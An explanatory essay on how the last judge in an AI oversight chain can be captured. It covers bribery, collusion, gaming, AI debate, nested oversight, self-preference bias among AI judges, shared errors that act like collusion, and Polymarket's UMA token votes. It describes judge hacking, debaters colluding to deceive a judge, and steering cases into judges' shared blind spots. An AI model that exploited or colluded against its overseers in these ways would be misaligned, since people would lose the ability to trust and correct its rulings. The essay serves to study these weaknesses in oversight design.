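# How the last judge in a chain of AI oversight can be bought, colluded with or gamed

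## What a final arbiter is and why its capture matters

AI systems produce far more output than people can check, so the companies that run them often have other AI systems check most of it and people review only the doubtful cases. This is an escalation chain, a series of judges in which a disputed ruling can pass to the next level. The final arbiter is the judge or body at the top, whose rulings nobody can appeal within the system. It may be a panel of people, a vote or the strongest model available. Scalable oversight methods, in which weaker judges supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, also need a final arbiter. When two AIs debate a question, for example, someone has to decide who won. A party that controls the final arbiter can obtain wrong rulings that nothing else in the system will correct.

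For example, a developer might sell an AI coding agent and charge a client $1,000 for each piece of code that passes review. A cheap model reviews every piece. If it is unsure, or if the developer or the client objects to its ruling, a stronger model reviews the piece again. A panel of three engineers settles any remaining disputes.

Published designs look much like this. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes using cheap models to sort incoming cases, mid-tier models to screen them, and top-tier models to rule on the ambiguous or risky ones. Human reviewers handle only cases that remain unresolved or carry high stakes. This is partly to save money and partly to protect reviewers' attention, since a mid-tier model that sent every doubt straight to people would overwhelm them with false alarms.

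In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) built and tested the model levels of such a chain for predicting which of two AI-written texts people would prefer. Each judge rules only if its confidence clears a threshold, and otherwise passes the pair to a stronger model. On one set of real chatbot conversations, the chain ruled on 79.1 percent of the pairs and agreed with people on more than 80 percent of those. Cheaper models made 88.1 percent of the rulings, and GPT-4, the strongest judge in the test, made the rest. The other 20.9 percent of pairs got no ruling, and in a full chain they would go to people.

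In content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a system that decides when to call a human by weighing the harm from an uncaught mistake against the cost of review. The paper counts a wrong ruling as caught once it reaches a human. That is a reasonable simplification if the human is honest and competent, but if someone has captured the human, escalation introduces the error.

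### Capture and honest error

A final arbiter is captured when its rulings reliably serve one party for reasons other than the merits. Buying is capture by payment, or by purchasing or renting the deciding votes or seats. Collusion is capture through an understanding between the arbiter and a party it judges. The understanding can be open or tacit, as when an engineer goes easy on a developer because she hopes to work there next year, even if she has never discussed it with anyone. Gaming means winning a ruling from an honest arbiter by exploiting its known errors, its rules or the evidence it sees. One gamed ruling is not capture, but a party that can repeat the exploit at will gets all the benefits of capture even though the arbiter is honest.

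The term "capture" comes from the study of regulation. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss define it as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action (quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). An arbiter that is only occasionally wrong does not fit this definition. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, places capture on a spectrum from weak to strong.

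Capture is hard to tell from honest error, partly because last judges decide so few cases. Suppose an honest panel errs in a tenth of its rulings, as often for the developer as against it. Twenty rulings would then contain about two errors, and there is a one in four chance that both would favour the developer. Six errors out of six in the developer's favour would be hard to attribute to luck, since the chance is 1 in 64, but it would take about 60 rulings to observe six errors.

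Even a lopsided record of rulings doesn't prove that a judge has been captured, because honest judges can share a bias. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, had three AI models decide 1,189 questions on which people had placed bets, all from the same evidence. The models' errors correlated at between 0.529 and 0.689, meaning they tended to fail on the same questions, though nobody had bribed or coordinated them. From outside, correlated failure could look much like collusion, and Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that AI supervisors which align with each other's judgments can produce either.

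*The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015) uses two cases of a blockchain vote on a fact to illustrate the problem. In the first, the truth is B, and 20 percent of the voters are attackers or have taken a bribe. In the second, the truth is A, and 80 percent are attackers or have taken a bribe to vote B. The software receives the same votes in both cases, so only someone with outside knowledge can tell them apart.

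Capture is easy to suspect, on the other hand, and Carpenter and Moss complain that observers diagnose it far too readily. Their example is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new federal railroad commission, because the commission would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only that one man with an interest in the matter predicted it.

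### Routes to the last ruling

The human record contains at least six ways of getting a final ruling that the merits would not support. In the coding example they would look like this:

- Payment. The developer bribes two of the three engineers or, where votes attach to something tradable, buys or rents the votes.
- A stake in the outcome. An engineer owns shares in the developer, or has a bet riding on the ruling, and needs no bribe.
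- Choosing who judges. The developer changes nobody's mind but has a say in who sits on the panel.
- Controlling the evidence. The engineers are honest and see only the test results that the developer chose to file.
- Exploiting known habits. The panel tends to believe long, confident explanations, so the developer trains its agent to write them.
- Leaving the seat empty. A party that likes the ruling below blocks new appointments, and the appeal never gets heard.

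### When capture pays

Let G be what a wrong final ruling is worth to a party, C the cost of securing it, q the chance of getting caught and F the penalty. Capture pays when

G > C + qF.

UMA is a blockchain service whose token holders settle disputes for the betting site Polymarket. UMA's *Known issues* states that its security requires the cost of corruption to stay above the profit from it, and concedes that bribery could break this requirement if an attacker can sway token holders with a small bribe instead of buying their tokens. Some of the cost can come after the vote, because UMA makes voters wait a week to withdraw their tokens, on the theory that a corrupt ruling would sink the token's price in the meantime and the corrupt voters would bear the loss.

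Suppose bribing two engineers would cost the developer $6,000 and carry a one in ten chance of a $50,000 penalty. The expected cost is $11,000, and one wrong approval brings in $1,000, so bribing them for a single ruling would lose money. But if the engineers stay bribed, the developer breaks even on the eleventh ruling and is $9,000 ahead after 20. A designer who compares the cost with the gain from only one ruling will wrongly conclude that the panel is safe. The danger comes from the repeat player, a party that appears before the same arbiters many times while its opponents appear once, because it can spread the cost of a bribe over many rulings.

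A party will pay more to bribe a judge whose ruling is final. Suppose a bad approval is worth $1,000 to the developer if it stands. If the developer bribes the people who run the stronger model, and the client appeals 70 percent of bad approvals to an honest panel that overturns them, each approval is worth only $300 on average. A bad approval from the panel itself is worth the full $1,000 because the client can't appeal it.

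G is the hardest term to estimate. Buterin calls a protocol exploitable if it offers "intrinsic opportunities for profitable attacks", and admits that nobody can measure all the outside ways of profiting from an attack. A designer can estimate roughly what it would cost to bribe three engineers, but it is much harder to know how much a ruling is worth to someone who has, say, shorted the client's shares.

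### How 20 appeals can decide 1,000 cases

Say 1,000 pieces of code go through the chain in a year. The two models reject 100 of them, and the developer, facing an honest panel, appeals the 20 rejections it has some hope of overturning. The panel therefore handles 2 percent of the cases. In real systems, the share that reaches the final arbiter is as small or smaller. Kota reports that users dispute about 1.5 percent of the outcomes proposed through UMA. The US Supreme Court hears fewer than 70 cases a term (Hirsch, Kastellec and Taboni, 2025, *Reviewing fast or slow*), while the federal trial courts alone closed 346,608 cases in the year to March 2018 (official statistics cited in Hübert, 2019, *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges*).

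A captured panel decides those 20 cases in the developer's favor. The developer then has an incentive to appeal the other 80 rejections too, which raises its possible gain from $20,000 to $100,000. The client can still appeal bad approvals, but it will lose. So the panel can affect any of the 1,000 cases that the developer cares enough about to appeal.

This has limits, because appeals cost money, a panel's time is limited, and a jump from 20 appeals to 100 would attract notice. In some chains the parties have no right of appeal. In the system that Jung and colleagues built, a case goes up when a judge's confidence is low, so a developer who wanted a case sent up would have to write code that leaves the lower model unsure. These limits don't protect cases in which the lower judges change their rulings because of what they expect from the top judge.

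### When a lower judge switches sides

Suppose the system grades the stronger model by whether its rulings match what the panel would decide. Let m be the model's confidence that a piece of code is bad, and c the probability that the panel is captured. A captured panel approves all the developer's code, and an honest one (for simplicity) always gets the merits right. Rejecting the code then matches the panel with probability (1 − c)m. Approving it matches in all other cases. The model does better by approving once (1 − c)m drops below one half, which happens when

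c > 1 − 1/(2m).

The threshold is higher for a judge that also values correct rulings, and it doubles if the judge values a correct ruling as much as a matching one.

| Confidence that the code is bad | Switches above this chance of capture, if graded on agreement alone | Switches above this chance, if it values being right equally |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 33% |
| 70% | 29% | 57% |
| 80% | 38% | 75% |
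| 90% | 44% | 89% |
| 100% | 50% | never |

As the chance of capture rises, a model graded only on agreement with the panel approves the closest cases first. Suppose that, of the 100 rejections, the model is 60 percent sure about 30, 80 percent sure about another 30 and 95 percent sure about the remaining 40. It approves the 30 closest cases if the chance of capture is 20 percent, 60 if it is 40 percent, and all 100 if it is above 50 percent. This happens without any appeal from the developer. The panel may even hear fewer cases as its influence grows, and an auditor who read only its rulings would miss most of the damage.

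The thresholds fall much further if the lower judge is penalized only when the panel reverses it and one side appeals more than the other. If the developer appeals every rejection and the client appeals one approval in five, a judge that is 90 percent sure the code is bad switches to approving it when the chance of capture reaches 7 percent. A judge that is 80 percent sure approves the code even if it knows the panel is honest, because an approval has a 16 percent chance of being reversed and a rejection has a 20 percent chance.

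Hübert reaches a similar result in a fuller model of courts, in which every judge is unbiased and the losing side chooses how much effort to put into its appeal. A trial judge who minds reversal more than she values a correct outcome favors the stronger party, meaning the one that can appeal more easily. If she minds reversal less, she favors the weaker party, because the stronger party's appeal is more likely to expose a mistake. The effect can be small. In Hübert's numerical example, a judge who minds reversal twice as much as she values being right needs to be about 53 percent sure, instead of 50, before she rules against the stronger party.

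A final arbiter that rules in haste can make the rulings below it worse. Hirsch and colleagues model a higher court that can reverse a ruling without studying the facts. A lower court that shares its values may then "pander" by ruling the way the higher court would guess, even though the facts point the other way, and it panders more when the higher court is busier. An overworked panel of engineers could have the same effect even if nobody corrupted it.

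An honest final arbiter likewise encourages honesty in the judges below it. Buterin proposed a voting scheme in which anyone can stake a large deposit on the claim that a vote went wrong. The users then choose between two versions of the system, one for each answer. If they choose correctly, lying is never profitable, and challenges should rarely be needed. Under his payoffs, a voter who challenges a false majority gains 55 units if the users choose correctly and loses 60 if they choose wrongly, while a voter who goes along with the majority earns 1. Once the chance of a wrong final choice passes about 47 percent, going along has the higher expected payoff.

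Evidence on whether real judges behave like this is mixed. *Strategic Anticipation and the Hierarchy of Justice in U.S. District Courts* (2008) examined trial-court cases from 1925 to 1996 that appeals courts later reviewed, and found that the expected response from those courts constrained trial judges. *An Examination of Strategic Anticipation of Appellate Court Preferences* (Boyd and Spriggs, 2009) looked at how trial judges cited Supreme Court precedents between 1970 and 2005 and found no sign of such a constraint. Citing a precedent differs from deciding who wins, so the null result doesn't rule the effect out. But federal judges have life tenure and aren't paid by their reversal rate, so they are a weak guide to judges that a system grades on agreement.

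AI judges are often designed to agree with the final arbiter. *Trust or Escalate*, by Jung and colleagues, sets its confidence thresholds on 500 human-labelled examples, and some versions of its method also show the judge model sample rulings from individual human annotators. *Distilled Human Judgment*, a proposal from a staff member at the Ethereum Foundation, gives the example of a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade and manages only 100. AI models compete to match her grades, and the best match grades the whole pile. If someone has bought her 100 grades, the model that copies them most faithfully wins the job, even if it has no suspicion that she is corrupt. The statistical guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* would not reveal the bribe, because it only covers agreement with whoever supplied the labels.

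## When the last judge is an AI model

Suppose the developer and the client replace the panel of three engineers with one strong AI model. Nobody can bribe it with money or the prospect of a job at the developer, but it may still be biased, and a party may still be able to game it. These risks depend partly on how disputes reach it. Researchers have closely studied one arrangement, called debate.

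### How debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a method of scalable oversight. It works like this:

- The judge faces a question it can't reliably answer alone, such as whether a piece of code is correct.
- Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers over several rounds, and each sees what the other has said so far.
- The judge reads the transcript and picks a winner.
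- If the debate is part of training, the winner gets a reward, so both models learn to argue in whatever way wins.

The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. A model that argues for bad code has to say something false, and an equally capable opponent has an incentive to find the false statement and show it to the judge. If the judge can recognize the flaw once it is pointed out, honesty is the winning strategy, even on questions the judge could not have answered alone.

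This assumes a neutral judge. Suppose instead that the judge rules for the developer with probability b whatever anyone argues, and otherwise decides correctly on the merits. The developer's model then always wins if the code is good and wins with probability b if it is bad, so getting the code right raises its chance of winning by only 1 − b. That gain is 100 percentage points with a neutral judge but 10 points if b is 90 percent. At that level of bias, the client's model also has little to gain from looking for bugs.

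Random mistakes by a judge do less damage than mistakes that follow a pattern, because debaters can learn the pattern and exploit it. A judge that randomly errs on 10 percent of good code and 10 percent of bad code still approves good code 80 percentage points more often than bad. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) calls the exploitation of patterned mistakes judge hacking, and cites theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win.

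The two models also have to be real opponents. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge instead.

### One small step decides the outcome

Debate can reduce how much the judge has to check by narrowing the dispute. Suppose two models agree on a program's input but disagree on its output after 1,024 steps. The judge asks both for the program's state after step 512. If their answers match, the disagreement arose in the second half, and if they differ, it arose in the first. The judge keeps halving the disputed section in this way. After ten halvings, one step remains, and the judge checks only that step.

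The ruling on that step then settles the whole case, so a bribe, a bias or an honest mistake has to affect only one step in 1,024. The dishonest model can also influence which step that is, by telling the truth about all the earlier ones. If the judge misreads 1 percent of steps, this program contains about ten that it would get wrong, and the dishonest model needs only one that leads to the output it is defending. So a judge that is 99 percent accurate on randomly chosen steps may be far less accurate on the steps it is asked to judge.

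Disputes over real code rarely break down this neatly, but a good critic does something similar. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a programming problem that asks for a tree (a branching diagram) with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. One model's solution called a request impossible only when s was less than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. A weaker model judging alone traced the solution on the sample inputs, found that it worked and accepted it. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge derived it independently and tried n = 3 and s = 3. The solution would allow this case even though the smallest possible sum is 5, so the judge could reject it without solving the original problem.

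In another of their cases, the code failed only when n was 0, and the critic correctly pointed this out. The judge drew up a table of checks, but its row for n = 0 included a special case that the code did not contain, and the judge rejected the objection with high confidence.

### When debate helps a weak judge

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer unopposed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes the experiments of 2023 and 2024, in which judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. This setup favors debate because nobody contradicts the consultant when it defends the wrong answer.

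Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weak AI judges on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller than in earlier work. According to Carro and colleagues, debate consistently beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters could see something the judge couldn't. Many of the early successes came from experiments in which the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from passing on evidence rather than from helping the judge reason.

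Newer experiments give a better idea of when debate works. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the source of the two coding cases above, reports an experiment with five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles, so a program could check every ruling. One model proposed a solution, a critic (another copy of the same model) agreed or disagreed with it, and neither had to defend something it thought was false. In three pairs, debate raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 percentage points over consultancy, although one of these gains fell to 7 points under a simpler prompt. In the other two pairs, debate made no difference.

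Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling good solutions from bad ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the failed pairs, the judge did its own checking in 82 percent of its correct rulings under consultancy, but in only 31 percent once a critic had joined in. It had begun to treat the critic's claims as testimony to summarize. Where debate did help, the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, and almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. This explanation of when debate helps is plausible but far from established, because it rests on only five pairs.

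Carro and colleagues tested people and models as judges, using claims about 10 little-known scientific and technological developments. For human judges, debate raised accuracy from 41.3 percent to 57.6 percent, while consultancy had no significant effect. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

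These figures don't show that people make better judges than weak models, although the paper's title suggests it. The researchers balanced the human group so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, which left much more room for improvement. Claude Sonnet 4 still did much better after an unhelpful debate than the human judges did after a helpful one.

None of these experiments trained the debaters to win over a particular judge. Carro and colleagues cite two studies that did use debate in training. Wells and colleagues (2026) found that it improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that it reduced reward hacking (gaming the score) compared with standard training on an AI's feedback. These findings are compatible, because debate may be a better way to use a flawed judge and still teach the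 debaters where the judge's flaws are.

### What happens as the gap in ability grows

A last judge that copes with today's models may not cope with the next ones. Engels and colleagues tried to put numbers on this using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer has rating G and the system it oversees has rating H, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

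Equal ratings give 50 percent, and an overseer 400 points behind wins one game in 11.

The researchers gave each model in the study one rating for how well it oversees and another for how well it evades oversight. They plotted both against the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when further ability no longer helps. They used the fitted lines to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points above it in general ability.

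| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two models is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, as one of five villagers, which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot harmful behavior hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7 percent is barely better than chance, since a judge that flips a coin wins half of all debates. A random player would almost never win the other games, so debate's higher score does not by itself show that it is far safer. More encouragingly, more capable judges did better at debate, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, attackers gained more from extra ability than overseers did because more of their backdoors worked, though those that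 worked were no harder to spot.

These estimates come from models no stronger than a version of GPT-4o, which is much weaker than today's best models. Wargames also used one of its contestants, Gemini 2.0 Flash, as the final judge. Gemini narrated each game and ruled on whether the AI had escaped.

Nested oversight is an attempt to cross a wide gap in small steps. A trusted model oversees one that is slightly more capable, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Let D be the total gap in general ability and A the overseer's advantage when the two sides are equally able. If skill rises point for point with general ability on both sides, the chance that all n steps succeed is

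P(n) = [1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400)]^(−n).

If a system is rated 1,000 points above the first overseer, and the game gives an overseer a 600-point advantage against a system of equal skill, a single step of oversight succeeds 9 percent of the time. With five steps of 200 points, each succeeds 91 percent of the time and all five succeed 62 percent of the time. If the game gives the overseer no advantage, extra steps lower the chance of success. Across a gap of 400 points, one step succeeds 9 percent of the time and two steps succeed 6 percent of the time.

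Engels and colleagues played only single steps and calculated the results for longer chains by multiplying the probabilities. This assumes that a failure at one step makes failure at the next no more likely, and they acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another. I think this is the weakest part of the case for nesting. A wrong approval at any step makes an untrustworthy model the judge of the next one. The easiest way to get a slightly less capable overseer is to use the new model's predecessor from the same developer, which may well have the same blind spots.

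### Judges that prefer their own answers

An AI judge may favor a party that uses the same model. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias in eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that doctors had asked at work, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did. All eight models favored their own answers, by 0.32 to 2.94 places.

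Because every judge ranked the same answers, a model would not appear biased just for writing better ones. A model might still see real merits in its own work that the others miss, but that can't be true of all eight. Judging by the figures, the models ranked their own answers about 3.4th on average, while the average place in a list of eight must be 4.5.

Hiding who wrote each answer does little to reduce the bias. On the same questions, the bias was 1.24 places when the names were hidden and 1.15 when the researchers revealed them. The judges are probably responding to a style or way of reasoning that resembles their own. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study doesn't establish how often the bias made a worse answer win.

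This preference extends to other models in the judge's family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older families of openly available models and never showed a judge its own output. Judges still gave their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from the other families gave it. Familiarity may explain much of this. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, word by word, and controlling for that shrank the effect by 61 percent.

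Changing which models sat on the panel changed the result of 18.5 percent of the comparisons, relative to a panel balanced across the families. A developer who couldn't influence any judge's rulings could therefore still gain a good deal from having a say in which model judges. The same judges were also easy to sway by accident, since a change in presentation unrelated to quality flipped the winner in 55.4 percent of pairs.

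Strict criteria do not always stop AI judges from favoring their own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models judge whether answers met requirements that a program could verify. When an answer failed a requirement, some judges were over 50 percent more likely to pass it if they had written it. On one coding test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to do so, though 97 percent of its verdicts were correct, so the ratio compares small error rates. But on medical conversations, two Llama models were harder on their own answers than on those of unrelated models.

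This kind of favoritism would be hard to see in the debate experiment by Elasky and colleagues. The judge, proposer and critic came from the same model family in all five pairs, so any preference for familiar arguments would have helped both sides. In a dispute between two companies that use different models, that preference would help one side over the other.

### How shared errors can act like collusion

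A panel of different models is the natural remedy, and Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference without removing it. But a panel corrects mistakes only if its members make different ones. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, set out to measure how alike the mistakes of two models are. They started from an existing measure. Let c be the share of questions on which the two models are both right or both wrong, and e the share one would expect if their errors were independent. Then

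k = (c − e) / (1 − e).

Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time would match on 82 percent of questions by chance. If they match on 91 percent, k is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave to each option.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark 39 other models' answers to exam-style questions. Judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after allowing for how accurate the models were. One Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51 percent to 41. They also compared 130 models and found that errors grew more alike as ability rose, even between models from different developers. The models dated from 2024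 or earlier, and the study doesn't establish why ability and similar errors are correlated. If the trend has continued, the judges on a panel of the best available models will be less independent of one another than those on a panel of weaker models.

Kota's test of three models on 1,189 betting questions shows how little a panel of AI judges can gain when its members err on the same questions. Each model alone was right about 82 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91 percent of the time, but it was right only 82.9 percent of the time. All three models would have been wrong on about seven questions, but they were all wrong on 114, which was more than half of the panel's wrong rulings.

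The models made some of the same errors because they saw the same evidence. On a question about whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live*, none of the ten search results mentioned him, and all three models wrongly concluded that he hadn't. In other cases the evidence they needed was present, but all three misread it in the same way.

A party that benefits from a wrong ruling can gain as much from an error the judges share as from a conspiracy among them, and in some ways more. If a developer's code falls within a blind spot that three models share, all three will approve it, even if they are kept apart, and the unanimous vote will make the ruling look safer than a split one would. The models need no agreement to do this, so an investigator would find no messages or payments. Three bribed engineers would have to trust one another, and any of them might confess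 or ask for more money.

Shared errors work like capture when they favor one party. That party may have learned where the judges' blind spot is and keep steering cases into it, or its model may belong to the same family as the judges, in which case the errors favor it without any effort on its part.

Adding more judges has not solved the problem so far. Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven judges, some voting independently and some deliberating. A weighted vote raised the accuracy of human panels from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, but no method significantly improved panels of AI judges. When similar judges deliberated, minorities with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than minorities with the wrong answer did. In diverse panels, minorities with the wrong answer switched more often, which is some reason to think that diversity matters more than the number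 of judges.

### AI rulings on disputed bets

Betting markets offer a test of AI judges on real disputes, since UMA's token holders have already voted on many of them. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested five models on 259 Polymarket questions that users had disputed and that had since reached a final outcome. Each model had web search and answered every question three times, and the researchers took its majority answer. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, matched the final outcome in 232 cases, or 89.58 percent, while the worst matched it in 71.43 percent.

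The score of 89.58 percent measures how often DeepSeek agreed with UMA, but the users were disputing whether UMA was right. The same score could therefore reflect very different levels of accuracy. DeepSeek disagreed with UMA on 27 of the 259 questions. Suppose that all the questions had yes-or-no answers and that UMA got 26 of them wrong. If DeepSeek disagreed with UMA on all 26, it was right on 258 questions, or 99.6 percent. If it agreed with UMA on all 26, it was right on only 206, or 79.5 percent.

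The figure may also overstate how well the models would do without help. Wen and colleagues told them to use only information from before UMA's decision, but only the prompt enforced this, so a model could have found the outcome in its search results. A question also needed only one dispute to be included. In the typical history the paper gives, a proposed answer is followed by a dispute, a new proposal and a final outcome, so some of these questions, presumably easier ones, may have ended without a token vote.

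The models were poor at predicting which questions would end in a dispute. Given only the rules of each market, the best model was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A designer who wanted to identify hard cases in advance and send them straight to a stronger judge would get little help from these predictions.

Kota tried a different approach, in which the models answer first and the questions they disagree on go to a person. When all three agreed and their average confidence was high, which happened on 47 percent of the questions, they were right 97.87 percent of the time. On the remaining 53 percent, the majority was right only about 69 percent of the time, so the rule does pick out the cases that need another look. However, Kota worked out the rule afterwards on the same questions, and no person ruled on the rest, so the accuracy of the whole chain is unknown.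 Sending more than half of all questions to a person would also be expensive.

Accuracy fell to 76.1 percent when the models discussed their answers. They changed only 88 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, which doesn't support Kota's explanation that confident models talked others out of correct answers. The OpenAI model finished at 74.4 percent after a net loss of ten answers, so it must have started at about 75 percent, although it scored 82 percent when working alone. Most of the drop therefore happened before any model read another's arguments, and its cause is unclear.

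Under Kota's escalation rule, 12 wrong answers would never have reached a person, because all three models gave them with high confidence. Unless a user could appeal, the AI panel would have been the final arbiter in those cases and in nearly half of the others. A party that wanted a wrong ruling could get one without fooling or bribing the human arbiters, as long as it could find a question to which all the models confidently gave the same wrong answer.

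## Polymarket and UMA: a token vote as the last judge

Wen and colleagues scored their AI models against the final outcomes of disputed Polymarket bets. In the most contested cases, a vote decides those outcomes. Anyone can vote by buying UMA, a cryptocurrency token, and staking it (locking it up as a deposit). Each token counts as one vote, and the losing side cannot appeal. Someone with enough money could therefore buy control of the vote, though the best-known disputes have so far produced more suspicion than proof. Public blockchains record both votes and bets, so outsiders can at least partly check whether voters have bet on the outcome.

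### From a $750 bond to a vote

A Polymarket share pays $1 if its answer wins and nothing if it loses. Once the event is over, the answer goes through a short escalation chain, which Polymarket describes as follows:

1. A proposer submits an answer and a bond, typically $750. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to dispute the answer by posting the same amount. If nobody does, it stands.
2. The first dispute resets the question, and a new proposal starts another two-hour window.
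3. A second dispute sends the question to the token holders, who debate it for 24 to 48 hours on the chat platform Discord and then spend about 48 hours voting.

The reset lets someone correct a careless answer without a vote, but few questions get a reset. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals in the blockchain records, or about 1 percent.

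According to Polymarket's *Resolution*, whoever wins the vote gets the bond back plus half of the other side's. A disputer risks $750 to win $375, so if she has no bet on the outcome, she should dispute only when she is more than two-thirds sure of winning. The bonds hardly matter to a trader who would lose $100,000 under the proposed answer. Two disputes put at most $1,500 at risk, so forcing a vote is worthwhile for him even if his chance of winning it is 2 percent.

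Voters submit encrypted votes for 24 hours and reveal them over the next 24. According to UMA's *FAQs*, an answer needs the votes of 65 percent of all staked tokens, and at least 5 million tokens must take part. If no answer meets both thresholds, the vote moves to the next round. The rules in UMA's *DVM 2.0* allow voters to delete the vote after four such delays. A group with a little over 35 percent of the stake can therefore block any answer, though it can't impose its own.

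### The price of one false vote

The vote is a Schelling game, which rewards voters for agreeing with the majority in the hope that they all expect one another to choose the true answer. UMA enforces this by slashing: it takes 0.1 percent of a voter's staked tokens for each vote on the losing side and divides the proceeds among the winners in proportion to their stakes. Suppose holders have staked 20 million tokens and split 65 to 35. The losing side loses 7,000 of its 7 million tokens, and the winning side's 13 million grow by the same amount, or 0.054 percent. The software has no independent way to tell which answer is true, so it penalizes an honest voter in the minority at the same rate as a bribed one.

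*Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026), a Barron's investigation, gives a token price of 51 cents, so a holder of 1.3 million tokens has a stake of about $663,000. If he votes with the minority, he loses $663 to slashing and forgoes a reward of at most about $357. Slashing therefore won't deter him if he has a bet worth much more than $1,000 and his vote might save it. If his tokens tip the vote, he loses nothing, because his side becomes the majority. Polymarket told Barron's that slashing creates "strong financial disincentives" to vote against a verifiable outcome, but these figures make that claim hard to believe.

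Slashing is much harder on people who would rather not vote. UMA takes as many tokens for a missed vote as for a wrong one, and Polymarket disputes led to 354 votes in March 2026 alone. A staker who missed all of them would have lost about 30 percent of her tokens that month, before staking income. If she has no time to study 354 questions, she can guess what the majority will choose or hand her votes to someone else.

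UMA.rocks collects votes from token holders who delegate to it. Cross's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* reports that it advertises a return of 21.12 percent a year to these holders. Cross also quotes Domer, a professional trader, who in April 2026 called UMA.rocks the most influential voter in the system and complained that the people who decide its votes have bets on the same markets.

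Encryption is supposed to keep voters from copying one another, but nothing prevents a voter from announcing his choice. One market asked whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026, with about $12 million of contracts depending on the answer. Devor reports that the odds of "Yes" climbed as high as 96.5 percent after a voter with roughly 10 percent of the vote announced on Discord that he had chosen it. There was no fresh news about a conversation. Devor doesn't report that this voter traded on his announcement, but a voter in that position could buy shares, announce his choice and sell at the higher price, whatever the final ruling.

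### The Ukraine mineral deal

In March 2025, Polymarket had a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. It resolved "Yes" although the two governments had reached no official agreement. *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025) reported suspicions that a large token holder had manipulated the vote. Polymarket acknowledged that the resolution was premature but defended the voting process.

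Reports differ on how many tokens the holder had. *Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket*, a less reliable source, attributes 5 million tokens in three accounts to this holder, or 25 percent of the votes. CoinDesk's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* names one account, BornTooLate.eth, with over 1.3 million. Even 25 percent is far below the 65 percent needed to win, so holders of at least another 40 percent of the staked tokens must also have voted "Yes".

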